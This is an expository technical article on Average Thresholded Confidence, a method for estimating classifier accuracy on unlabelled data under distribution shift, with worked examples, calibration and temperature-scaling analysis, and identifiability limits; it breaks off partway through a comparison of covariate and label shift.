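# Average Thresholded Confidence as an estimate of classifier accuracy under distribution shift and as a training target

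## Estimating accuracy when the new data has no labels

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates how accurate a classifier is on data that nobody has labelled. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. ATC's estimate is the fraction of predictions on the new data whose confidence exceeds a threshold. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. In December 2025, a training method called Temp-SCONE put the same quantity into a loss function (the number that training drives down), so ATC is now also used as a training target.

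Developers need to estimate accuracy without labels once a classifier is deployed. A hospital that installs a model for reading MRI scans may use a different scanning protocol from the hospital that supplied the training images, and it may have no expert free to annotate its own scans. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give this as a case where it is hard to tell whether the model still works. Paying for labels does not always solve the problem either. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give the example of licence-plate recognition, where labelling every car would still leave out much of the variety of light and weather on real roads.

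### From logits to a measured accuracy

For each input, a neural network with *k* classes computes *k* real numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. If a network outputs logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "fox", softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the prediction is "dog".

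That largest probability, 0.844, is the usual confidence score. The other common choice is the negative entropy, the sum of $p_j \log p_j$ over the classes. It is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out.

To measure a classifier's accuracy, developers run it on labelled examples held back from training and calculate the fraction it gets right. With 10,000 examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate also applies to future inputs if they come from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

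Accuracy on held-out data can be a poor estimate of accuracy on new data when the two come from different distributions. Deng and Zheng trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on two other collections of the same ten digits. It got 64.08% right on USPS, which consists of digits scanned from mail, and 25.46% right on SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. The network's accuracy on held-out MNIST digits is a single figure, so it cannot match both results.

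### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The source is the distribution whose labelled data developers used to train and validate the classifier. The target is the shifted distribution, for which they have only unlabelled inputs. Let *x* be an input and *y* its true class, with subscripts *s* and *t* for source and target.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$, but the relation between an input and its label stays the same, $p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)$. For example, a phone app that learned to recognise dogs from summer photographs receives darker pictures in December, but the correct label for a dog is still "dog". *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives changes in lighting and medical diagnosis in a new population as examples. Garg and colleagues also require that the target contain no inputs that the source could never produce,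 since the source labels give no information about them.

Label shift changes how common each class is but not the distribution of inputs within each class, so $p_s(y) \neq p_t(y)$ while $p_s(x|y) = p_t(x|y)$. For example, a clinic sees far more influenza in January than in July, but influenza produces the same symptoms in both months. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses this setting.

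In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the kinds of examples within them change. For instance, a classifier that learned "dog" from spaniels and terriers might be tested on huskies. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) includes photographs of breeds, species and human ages absent from the training data, which a deep network misclassified with high confidence.

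In practice, we don't know in advance which of these changes has happened. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that unlabelled data generally cannot settle the question. The changes may also occur together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with a new population combined with faulty data, and observes that research on label-free estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

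### Calibration, and why it does not travel

There would be an easy way to estimate accuracy if confidence could be taken at face value. A classifier is calibrated when predictions made with confidence *p* are correct a fraction *p* of the time. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence:

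$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Averaging both sides over all the predictions gives the accuracy on the left and the mean confidence on the right. So if a classifier were calibrated on the target data, its mean confidence there would equal its accuracy, which we could then compute without labels. This estimate is called average confidence (AC).

Most neural networks are not calibrated, even on source data. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Guo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 10% on most of their datasets, and 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. That network was overconfident, and they suggest this is partly because a large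 network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive constant *T* before softmax. Developers choose the *T* that maximizes the likelihood of the validation data's true labels. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. With *T* = 2, for example, the 0.844 for "dog" drops to 0.629. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. The method still does well on unshifted data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it cut the error of a 50-layer network on the ten-class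 CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%.

The improvement tends to disappear under shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted the temperature on ordinary validation images and then applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Calibration error was low for mild distortions and rose markedly with strength, though it stayed below that of the unscaled network. Later studies found less benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, found that a temperature fitted on clean images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. The mean calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on Earth observation data, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied a temperature fitted on one chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, to another, MIMIC-CXR.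 Calibration improved marginally at best, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. This happened because the fitted temperature was below 1, which pushed every probability towards the extremes, including those for wrong predictions.

Source calibration can still carry over under covariate shift, and Dong and colleagues proved exactly when it does. At every confidence level, the inputs that receive that confidence must have the same average true class probabilities over the source as over the target. The distributions themselves may differ a great deal. In the paper's example, source inputs cluster around −0.5 and target inputs around 0.5, but the classifier treats *x* and −*x* alike. Inputs at −1 and at 1 both receive confidence 0.75, and both have a true probability of 0.5, so moving weight from one to the other leaves the classifier overconfident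 by the same amount.

A classifier that is calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target. Suppose that on the source it assigns a confidence of 0.9 only to sharp photographs, and classifies 90% of them correctly. On the target it also assigns 0.9 to blurred photographs, but classifies only 60% of those correctly. Its accuracy at that confidence is then below 90% on the target. Checking directly whether calibration carries over would require knowing the true class probabilities on the target, which is close to the information that was missing in the first place. Average confidence therefore tends to overestimate accuracy, and *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that it did so on shifted data.

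### The estimation problem

The problem that ATC addresses has three givens: a fixed classifier *f*, labelled validation data from the source that played no part in training, and unlabelled inputs from the target. The required output is one number, an estimate of

$$\text{acc}_t(f) = P_{(x,y) \sim \text{target}}\big(f \text{ assigns } x \text{ to class } y\big)$$

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states the goal as a small absolute gap between estimated and true accuracy. Researchers can compute this gap by testing on labeled datasets and hiding the labels from the estimator. The average gap over many target datasets is the mean absolute estimation error (MAE).

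The target must have the same classes as the source. Deng and Zheng warn that their estimators would still return an accuracy for a dataset with entirely different classes, and that the number would be plainly wrong.

Detecting a distribution shift is a different task from estimating accuracy, and doing it well may be of little help in estimating accuracy. Deng and Zheng tested a classifier trained on COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday scenes, on Caltech, whose pictures have simple backgrounds and prominent objects. The two datasets were very far apart by a standard measure of distance. A regression that inferred accuracy from this distance predicted 79.77% on Caltech, but the true accuracy was 93.40% because the unfamiliar pictures were easy to classify.

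Out-of-distribution detection examines each input and tries to flag those that belong to no known class, so that the system can decline to answer. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from accuracy estimation, which keeps every input and estimates how many predictions are right. An accuracy estimate does not have to identify individual mistakes. Chen and colleagues treat that as a further and harder task, since someone can know that a fifth of the predictions are wrong without knowing which ones. Domain adaptation changes the classifier to suit the target data, whereas accuracy estimation leaves *f* unchanged, so a bad estimate does not make its predictions worse.

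### How ATC arose

Softmax outputs were used to predict whether a classifier is correct before ATC. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest softmax probability to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Its value was misleading as a probability of being correct, since a digit classifier given random noise had an average confidence of 91%, and even wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 averaged 80%. It was much more useful for ranking predictions. A randomly chosen correct prediction on CIFAR-10 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time.

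If correct predictions mostly have higher confidence than wrong ones, a threshold might separate the two well enough to estimate accuracy by counting the predictions above it. Deng and Zheng tried this as a simple baseline, using a fixed threshold. They tested it on a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a photograph classifier trained on COCO.

| Target dataset | True accuracy (%) | Estimate, threshold 0.7 | Estimate, threshold 0.8 | Estimate, threshold 0.9 |
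|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.46 | 10.09 | 7.97 | 7.03 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.08 | 43.60 | 37.22 | 32.94 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.13 | 88.34 | 84.32 | 78.61 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.40 | 93.28 | 90.78 | 87.71 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.83 | 90.17 | 86.50 | 81.33 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the method does very well on photographs and badly on digits. At 0.9, its estimates are off by several points on photographs too. Deng and Zheng considered it infeasible to pick the best threshold, because the target data has no labels and keeps changing, but thought the drawback worth addressing. A year later, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) found the same sensitivity in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, where moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 changed the typical error on photographs by 5.44 points. They suggested that a strategy for selecting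 thresholds might make the approach practical.

Garg and colleagues set the threshold on the labelled source data, at the point where the fraction of examples above it equals the classifier's source accuracy, and then used the same threshold on the target data. Each classifier gets its own threshold, and no target labels are needed. They presented this rule as an answer to the question from the two earlier papers, and its success on real datasets as an empirical finding. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still treated ATC as one of the existing methods that their own estimator extends, by fitting separate parameters for each class.

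## How the ATC estimate is computed

ATC uses the classifier's output probabilities on the source validation data, the true labels of that data, and the output probabilities on the target. The network's weights and training history do not enter the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Compute a confidence score for every source validation example and every target input.
2. Measure the source error, which is the fraction of validation examples that the classifier gets wrong.
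3. Choose the ATC threshold so that the fraction of source examples scoring below it equals the source error.
4. Report the fraction of target inputs scoring at or above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Write $s(x)$ for the confidence score, $f(x)$ for the predicted class and $\tau$ for the threshold. Step 3 chooses $\tau$ to satisfy

$$P_{x \sim \text{source}}\big(s(x) < \tau\big) = P_{(x,y) \sim \text{source}}\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

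and step 4 computes

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t(f) = P_{x \sim \text{target}}\big(s(x) \geq \tau\big)$$

If the classifier makes *m* errors on the validation set, we sort the validation scores and put the threshold just above the *m*-th lowest. When several examples share that score, there may be no threshold with exactly *m* scores below it, so Garg and colleagues choose the one that brings the number of scores below it as close as possible to *m*.

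### A ten-example case

Suppose the validation set has ten examples and the classifier gets two of them wrong, the ones with scores 0.90 and 0.51. Its source accuracy is 80%, so two scores must lie below the threshold. The second-lowest score is 0.62 and the third-lowest is 0.80, so any threshold between them works, for example 0.70.

| Score | Prediction | Side of the threshold | Type of mistake |
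|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | above | |
| 0.98 | correct | above | |
| 0.97 | correct | above | |
| 0.95 | correct | above | |
| 0.93 | correct | above | |
| 0.90 | wrong | above | false accept |
| 0.85 | correct | above | |
| 0.80 | correct | above | |
| 0.62 | correct | below | false reject |
| 0.51 | wrong | below | |

A false accept is a wrong prediction that scores above the threshold, and a false reject is a correct prediction that scores below it. This example has one of each, so the number of predictions above the threshold equals the number of correct predictions. Each count is eight, and seven predictions are in both groups. The mean of the ten scores is 0.85, so average confidence would overestimate the source accuracy by five percentage points.

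Ten target inputs might have scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.89, 0.86, 0.82, 0.59, 0.57, 0.48 and 0.41. Four of them are below 0.70, so the ATC estimate is 60%. Average confidence on the same inputs is 74.8%. From source to target, average confidence fell by about 10 points and the ATC estimate fell by 20, because a score of 0.59 counts as a whole error in ATC but as 0.59 of a correct answer in average confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which applies the same threshold rule to a different score, says the benefit is that the score no longer has to be numerically accurate and only has to fall on the right side of the threshold.

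The published code finds the threshold in a slightly different way. The copy hosted by CNR, Italy's National Research Council, starts with a threshold below every score and moves it up past one validation example at a time. It keeps the threshold at which the numbers of false accepts and false rejects are closest. Passing a wrong prediction removes one false accept, and passing a correct one adds one false reject, so false accepts minus false rejects falls by one at every step. This difference starts at *m*, the number of errors, and reaches zero after *m* examples, which is where step 3 puts the threshold.

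On the source data, this code overestimates accuracy by one example. It sets the threshold equal to the last score it passed (0.62 in the ten-example case) and then counts every score greater than or equal to that value, so it would give 90% instead of 80%. With 10,000 validation examples, the error would be 0.01 percentage points.

### Which side is accuracy

ATC refers to different fractions in different papers. Garg and colleagues write their formulas in terms of error, so their estimate is the fraction below the threshold. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) does the same, while Li and colleagues use the fraction above the threshold as an estimate of accuracy. The versions are equivalent because the two fractions add up to one.

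In ATC, the fraction of scores below the threshold is the estimated error, not the estimated accuracy. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) states the rule for any performance metric between 0 and 1, and sets the fraction below the threshold equal to that metric. This matches ATC if the metric is error, but if it is accuracy, the estimate moves in the wrong direction. In the ten-example case, eight source scores would have to lie below the threshold, so the threshold would be between 0.97 and 0.98. Nine of the ten target scores are below that, so the estimated accuracy would rise from 80% to 90% on data where the classifier is clearly less confident. Checking the formula on source data would not expose the error, because both versions give an estimated accuracy of 80% there.

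The training method Temp-SCONE (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has a related inconsistency. The paper defines ATC as the fraction of predictions with scores below the threshold, but the training algorithm treats a fall in ATC on source data as a loss of confidence. Under this definition, a fall means that fewer predictions have low scores, so confidence has gone up.

### Why the errors can cancel

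Every prediction is either correct or wrong, and either above or below the threshold. Let *a* be the fraction of predictions that are correct and above, FA the fraction of false accepts, and FR the fraction of false rejects. The ATC estimate counts everything above the threshold, which is *a* + FA. True accuracy counts everything correct, which is *a* + FR. Subtracting gives

$$\text{estimated accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = \text{FA} - \text{FR}$$

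This identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any classifier, score, threshold and dataset. Step 3 makes the right-hand side zero on the source validation data. On the target, the estimate is exactly right when false accepts and false rejects are equally common (the balance condition), too high when false accepts are more common, and too low when false rejects are more common. Whether the balance condition still holds after a shift depends on how the shift changes the scores of correct and wrong predictions.

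If someone labels the ten target inputs in the example and finds errors at 0.96, 0.89, 0.59 and 0.48, the true accuracy is 60%, which matches the estimate. But ATC has put four of the ten predictions on the wrong side of the threshold: those at 0.96 and 0.89 are false accepts, and those at 0.57 and 0.41 are false rejects. If the prediction at 0.41 is also wrong, there are two false accepts but only one false reject. True accuracy drops to 50%, and the estimate is ten points too high. A threshold between 0.82 and 0.86 would have given the correct estimate, but we need the target labels to know that. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the target in principle has its own threshold, different from the source's.

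An exact ATC estimate on source data is no evidence that the score is any good, because equal numbers of false accepts and false rejects cancel out in the total. If accuracy is 80%, false accepts can make up at most 20% of all predictions, since only 20% are wrong. With as many false rejects, ATC misjudges 40% of the predictions and its estimate is still exact. Even a random score gives an exact estimate on source data. The threshold then rejects a random 20% of source predictions, so false accepts (80% of the wrong predictions) and false rejects (20% of the correct ones) each make up 16% of the total. On the target, the estimate would still be about 80%, whatever the classifier's accuracy had become.

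Garg and colleagues interpret ATC as a second classifier that labels each prediction "correct" or "incorrect". If it did this perfectly, the accuracy estimate would also be perfect, but they consider that unrealistic. They expect only that most predictions above the threshold are correct, that most below it are wrong, and that the wrong predictions above it are offset by the correct ones below it.

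This cancellation does not help a system that uses the same threshold to decide which predictions to act on. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. If the score ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, a classifier with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of inputs without a mistake. The ATC threshold accepts 80% of the source data, but in the ten-example case only seven of the eight accepted predictions are correct, or 87.5%. The false reject at 0.62 offsets the false accept at 0.90 in the accuracy estimate, but a user who relied on the prediction at 0.90 would still have relied on a wrong one.

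### Choosing the score

The ATC estimate depends only on the order in which the score ranks predictions. Maaz and colleagues call this the Ordering Lemma. If two scores rank all possible outputs identically, the *m* lowest-scoring source examples are the same under both. The thresholds may differ, but they separate the same outputs, so the same target inputs fall below them. Squaring every score, for instance, changes the threshold but not the ATC estimate. It would change average confidence, which uses the score values themselves. Overconfidence is therefore less of a problem for ATC, because the estimate does not change if overconfidence raises all the scores but preserves their order on source and target together.

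With two classes, the largest probability and the negative entropy rank inputs identically. If the larger probability is *a*, the negative entropy is $a \log a + (1-a)\log(1-a)$, and its slope, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, is positive whenever *a* is above one half. Maaz and colleagues prove that four other scores give the same ranking, including the sum of squared probabilities (or its square root) and several measures of distance from the uniform distribution. All six scores therefore give the same ATC estimate on a two-class problem.

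With three classes, the scores can disagree. Consider two predictions:

| Prediction | Probabilities | Largest probability | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.742 |
| Q | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.950 |

Q scores higher on largest probability, while P scores higher on negative entropy because it gives the third class almost no probability. If the threshold for each score falls between P and Q, ATC counts P as an error when it uses the largest probability and Q as an error when it uses negative entropy.

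Some scores with different names are equivalent. Li and colleagues also try a score called Doctor, which can be rearranged as $1 - 1/\sum_j p_j^2$. It increases with the sum of squared probabilities, so it ranks inputs the same way as that sum and, by the Ordering Lemma, gives the same ATC estimate. Their Energy score, $T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, is computed from the logits and can rank inputs differently from scores based on the softmax probabilities, because adding the same positive amount to every logit raises the Energy score but leaves those probabilities unchanged.

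Maaz and colleagues compared six scores using DistilBERT, a small language model, on three text datasets: tweets labelled with 6 emotions, tweets labelled with 20 emojis, and banking queries labelled with 77 purposes. From each dataset they made a series of problems, using the first two classes, then the first three, and so on, and they repeated each estimate on 1,000 random resamples of the validation data. With two classes, all six scores gave identical results on every run, consistent with the theorem. With all six emotions, the average error was 1.33 points for the largest probability and 1.26 for negative entropy. The largest probability had the lowest error in 39 of the 75 multi-class problems from the banking data and 7 of the 18 from the emoji data, but in none of the 4 from the emotion data. Because the differences were mostly around a tenth of a point, they recommend the largest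 probability, which is the fastest to compute.

These experiments used the datasets' own test splits as targets, so there was no deliberate shift between source and target. Garg and colleagues did test under shift, and their results show larger differences. Without temperature scaling, negative entropy had the lower error in all 19 groups of multi-class target datasets they report. For versions of ImageNet (a large photograph collection) that were collected separately from the original, the error was 2.06 points with negative entropy and 3.88 with the largest probability. These results favour negative entropy when the outputs are not temperature-scaled and a shift is likely. With temperature scaling, negative entropy had the lower error in only 12 of the 19 groups.

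### What temperature scaling changes

With two classes, the largest probability after scaling with temperature *T* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

where *d* is the gap between the two logits. A larger gap gives a larger probability at every temperature, so the ranking depends only on *d* and never on *T*. By the Ordering Lemma, scaling then has no effect on the ATC estimate.

This holds only if we refit the threshold after scaling. Suppose the classifier in the ten-example case has two classes and we apply *T* = 2. The scores of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.85 drop to 0.56, 0.67 and just over 0.70. Three source examples are now below the old threshold of 0.70, so the estimate on the source is 70%, although the accuracy is still 80%. The refitted threshold lies between 0.56 and 0.67, which returns the estimate to 80%.

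With three or more classes, the largest probability depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}$$

At low temperatures the nearest competitor dominates the sum. At high temperatures all the competitors matter about equally, and what counts is how far the top logit is above the average. A prediction with one close competitor and several distant ones therefore ranks low when *T* is small and high when *T* is large. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes:

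| Image | Probabilities at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 0.3 | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

From most to least confident, the order is B, A, C at the lowest temperature, A, B, C at the middle temperature, and A, C, B at the highest. If these were validation images and the classifier had got one of them wrong, only C would fall below the threshold at the lowest and middle temperatures, and only B at the highest.

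The new ranking usually gave better estimates in experiments by Garg and colleagues, who fitted the temperature on the same validation data as the threshold. With the largest probability as the score, scaling reduced the mean absolute estimation error in all 19 multi-class groups. The error fell from 5.93 to 3.09 points for artificially corrupted photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, but only from 1.65 to 1.62 for Amazon reviews. With negative entropy, scaling reduced the error in 13 groups and increased it in 6. The worst case was corrupted photographs from the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the error rose from 2.61 to 4.89 points. It also rose there with a second network architecture, from 2.12 to 5.06, so the increase was probably not specific to one model.

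Li and colleagues found that temperature scaling did not help on average. Across their three image tasks, all with very unequal class sizes, ATC had an error of 4.38 points without it and 4.45 with it. Rabanser and Papernot also conclude that such calibration rarely changes the ranking enough to help a classifier decide when to abstain. Their result is consistent with the gains on ImageNet because they measure how well the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. An ATC estimate can improve without better separation if the predictions that cross the threshold bring the numbers of false accepts and false rejects closer together.

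Scaling before ATC is therefore a reasonable default when the confidence score is the largest probability, but with negative entropy it could make the estimate better or worse. Scaling has no benefit in a two-class problem.

### The guarantee on source data

Step 3 makes the estimate match the accuracy on the validation sample, but that sample is only a finite draw from the source distribution. Proposition 2 of Garg and colleagues bounds the discrepancy on the source distribution as a whole. With *n* validation examples, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

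$$\Big| P_{\text{source}}\big(s(x) < \tau\big) - P_{\text{source}}\big(f(x) \neq y\big) \Big| \leq 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof accounts for two sampling errors. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the first, which is the gap between the classifier's error on the sample and its error on the whole source distribution. The second is the corresponding gap for the fraction of scores below the threshold. Because we choose the threshold after seeing the data, we need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides. Each gap is at most $\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$. The sample error and the sample fraction below the threshold are equal by construction, so their values on the full distribution differ by at most the sum of the two gaps.

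For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\log 80$ is about 4.38. Each gap is then at most 1.48 percentage points, and the bound is 2.96 points. With 1,000 examples the bound grows to 9.4 points, and a bound of one point requires almost 88,000 examples.

These numbers apply only to new data from the source distribution, where ATC is unnecessary because the validation labels already measure accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, that measurement is within 1.36 points of the true source accuracy at the same sample size and confidence level. The proposition also holds for any fixed score without ties, including the random numbers described above, so it cannot help in choosing a score.

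The bound also assumes that we fix the score before looking at the validation data. Garg and colleagues fitted the temperature on the same examples as the threshold, which breaks this assumption when there are three or more classes, because the ranking of examples by score then depends on the sample. With only one fitted constant, the effect is probably small for large *n*, but the bound doesn't include it. Using separate validation examples for the temperature and the threshold avoids the problem.

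The proposition gives no bound for the target distribution. The target count has its own sampling error, with a standard error of about 2.2 points for 500 inputs and an estimate of 60%. More inputs reduce this error. But if the shift has made false accepts five points more common than false rejects, the estimate will be five points too high however much validation data and unlabelled target data we collect.

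## What must stay fixed for the estimate to be right

The ATC threshold comes from source data, so the estimate on the target is right only if some property of the classifier's mistakes is the same in the source and target data. Unlabelled data alone cannot establish this. Garg and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every method that estimates accuracy without target labels.

### When accuracy can be known without labels

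Suppose we know exactly the source distribution of inputs and labels, $p_s(x, y)$, and the target distribution of inputs, $p_t(x)$. We still don't know the target labelling, $p_t(y|x)$, which is the probability of each label given the input on the target.

A quantity is identifiable if what we know and assume leaves only one possible value for it. Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $p_s(x, y)$, $p_t(x)$ and our assumptions about the shift leave only one possible target labelling.

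One direction is short. If only one labelling is possible, we can compute any classifier's error by averaging, over the target inputs, the probability that the label differs from the prediction. The proof of the other direction uses two classes, 0 and 1:

1. Suppose two labellings, *p* and *p′*, both fit everything we know, but differ on some inputs that occur on the target.
2. Build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever *p* gives class 1 a higher probability than *p′* does, and predicts 1 wherever *p* gives it a lower one.
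3. Wherever the labellings differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under *p* than under *p′*. Everywhere else the two chances are equal.
4. The classifier's error is therefore higher under *p*. Both labellings fit the same data, so no method can tell from that data which error is the true one.

The gap between the two errors is the average disagreement between the labellings:

$$\text{err}_p(f) - \text{err}_{p'}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}} \big| p(y{=}1|x) - p'(y{=}1|x) \big|$$

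For example, suppose half of the target photographs were taken by day and half at night. Class 1 has a probability of 0.9 by day and 0.3 at night under the first labelling, and 0.7 by day and 0.5 at night under the second.

| Classifier | Error under the first labelling | Error under the second labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0 by day and 1 at night | 80% | 60% |
| Predicts 1 by day and 0 at night | 20% | 40% |
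| Always predicts 1 | 40% | 40% |

The first row is the classifier from the proof, and its errors under the two labellings differ by 20 points, as the formula requires. The classifier in the last row always predicts 1 and has an error of 40% under both labellings, so we could know its accuracy without knowing which labelling is true. This shows a limit of the proposition, because the proof builds a classifier to suit the two labellings, whereas a developer wants to know the accuracy of a classifier they already have.

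This exception depends on having only a few candidate labellings. If every labelling is possible, the target labels might agree with all of any given classifier's predictions or with none of them. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) applies this kind of argument to calibration error. Any given model would be calibrated under one labelling and badly miscalibrated under another, with the same inputs and confidences in both cases. An estimator that uses no labels must return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

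Wang puts the estimate's worst-case error at one half or more. This requires accuracy to exceed confidence by 1 at every confidence level, which is possible only where confidence is zero. The argument still works if every label contradicts the model's prediction, but the lower bound falls to half the mean confidence, or 45 percentage points for a model with a mean confidence of 90%.

Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the inputs. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about thresholds in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, with a separate threshold for each class chosen so that the set contains the true label often enough. They construct two target distributions with identical inputs. In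 one, a class also occurs in a region where the classifier gives it low probability, so that class needs a more lenient threshold. No amount of unlabelled data can show which distribution is the real one.

Labelled examples from the target distribution make it possible to estimate the thresholds directly. With *K* classes and a fixed confidence level, finding every threshold to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log K / \varepsilon^2$ labelled target examples per class, so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many.

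Learning theory has a standard bound that separates what we can measure from what we have to assume. As Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets it out, the target error is at most the sum of three terms:

- the classifier's source error
- a discrepancy, which measures how much more the classifier can disagree with the members of a chosen family of classifiers on target inputs than on source inputs
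- the smallest total of source error and target error that any one member of that family achieves

The first two terms can be estimated from only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The last term is small only if a single classifier in the family fits both the source and target labels well, and in general it cannot be estimated without target labels. Stavropoulos tightens other parts of the bound but keeps this term, which is known to be unavoidable in the worst case.

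### Two explanations of the same data

An assumption about the type of shift can supply the missing information. Under covariate shift, the target labelling is the same as the source labelling, which we know. We can then calculate the target error by reweighting the source examples:

$$\text{err}_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{source}} \left[ \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} \, \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\} \right]$$

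The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. A mistake on the source counts three times if inputs like it are three times as common on the target as on the source. This weighting requires that every input that can occur on the target can also occur on the source.

Under label shift, the weight is $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ instead. We have no target labels to count, but we know the distribution of inputs within each class because label shift leaves it unchanged. The target inputs are a mixture of these distributions, and we can solve for the proportions as long as no class's distribution is a linear combination of the others. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that the target distribution is identifiable under broader conditions than label shift. Those conditions also require the class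 distributions to be linearly independent and every class to occur in the target data.

Covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same data but imply different errors. Garg and colleagues conclude in Corollary 1 that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every type of shift. They illustrate this with two bell curves. In a numerical version of their example, each input is one number. Inputs of class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and those of class 1 follow one with mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. On the source, the classes are equally common. On the target, 90% of the inputs come from the curve centred on −1 and 10% from the one centred on +1.

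The label shift explanation is that class 0 now makes up 90% of the data. The covariate shift explanation is that low inputs have become more common, while each input keeps the label probabilities it had on the source. The two explanations give individual inputs different label probabilities. For example, an input at +1 belongs to class 1 with probability 88% under covariate shift and 45% under label shift.

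Now take a classifier that predicts class 1 for every input above some cut, with a confidence that depends only on the distance from the cut and rises with it. These are its errors on the target for two positions of the cut, together with the error that ATC estimates:

| Position of the cut | True error under covariate shift | True error under label shift | Error estimated by ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
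| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 9.1% | 12.1% |

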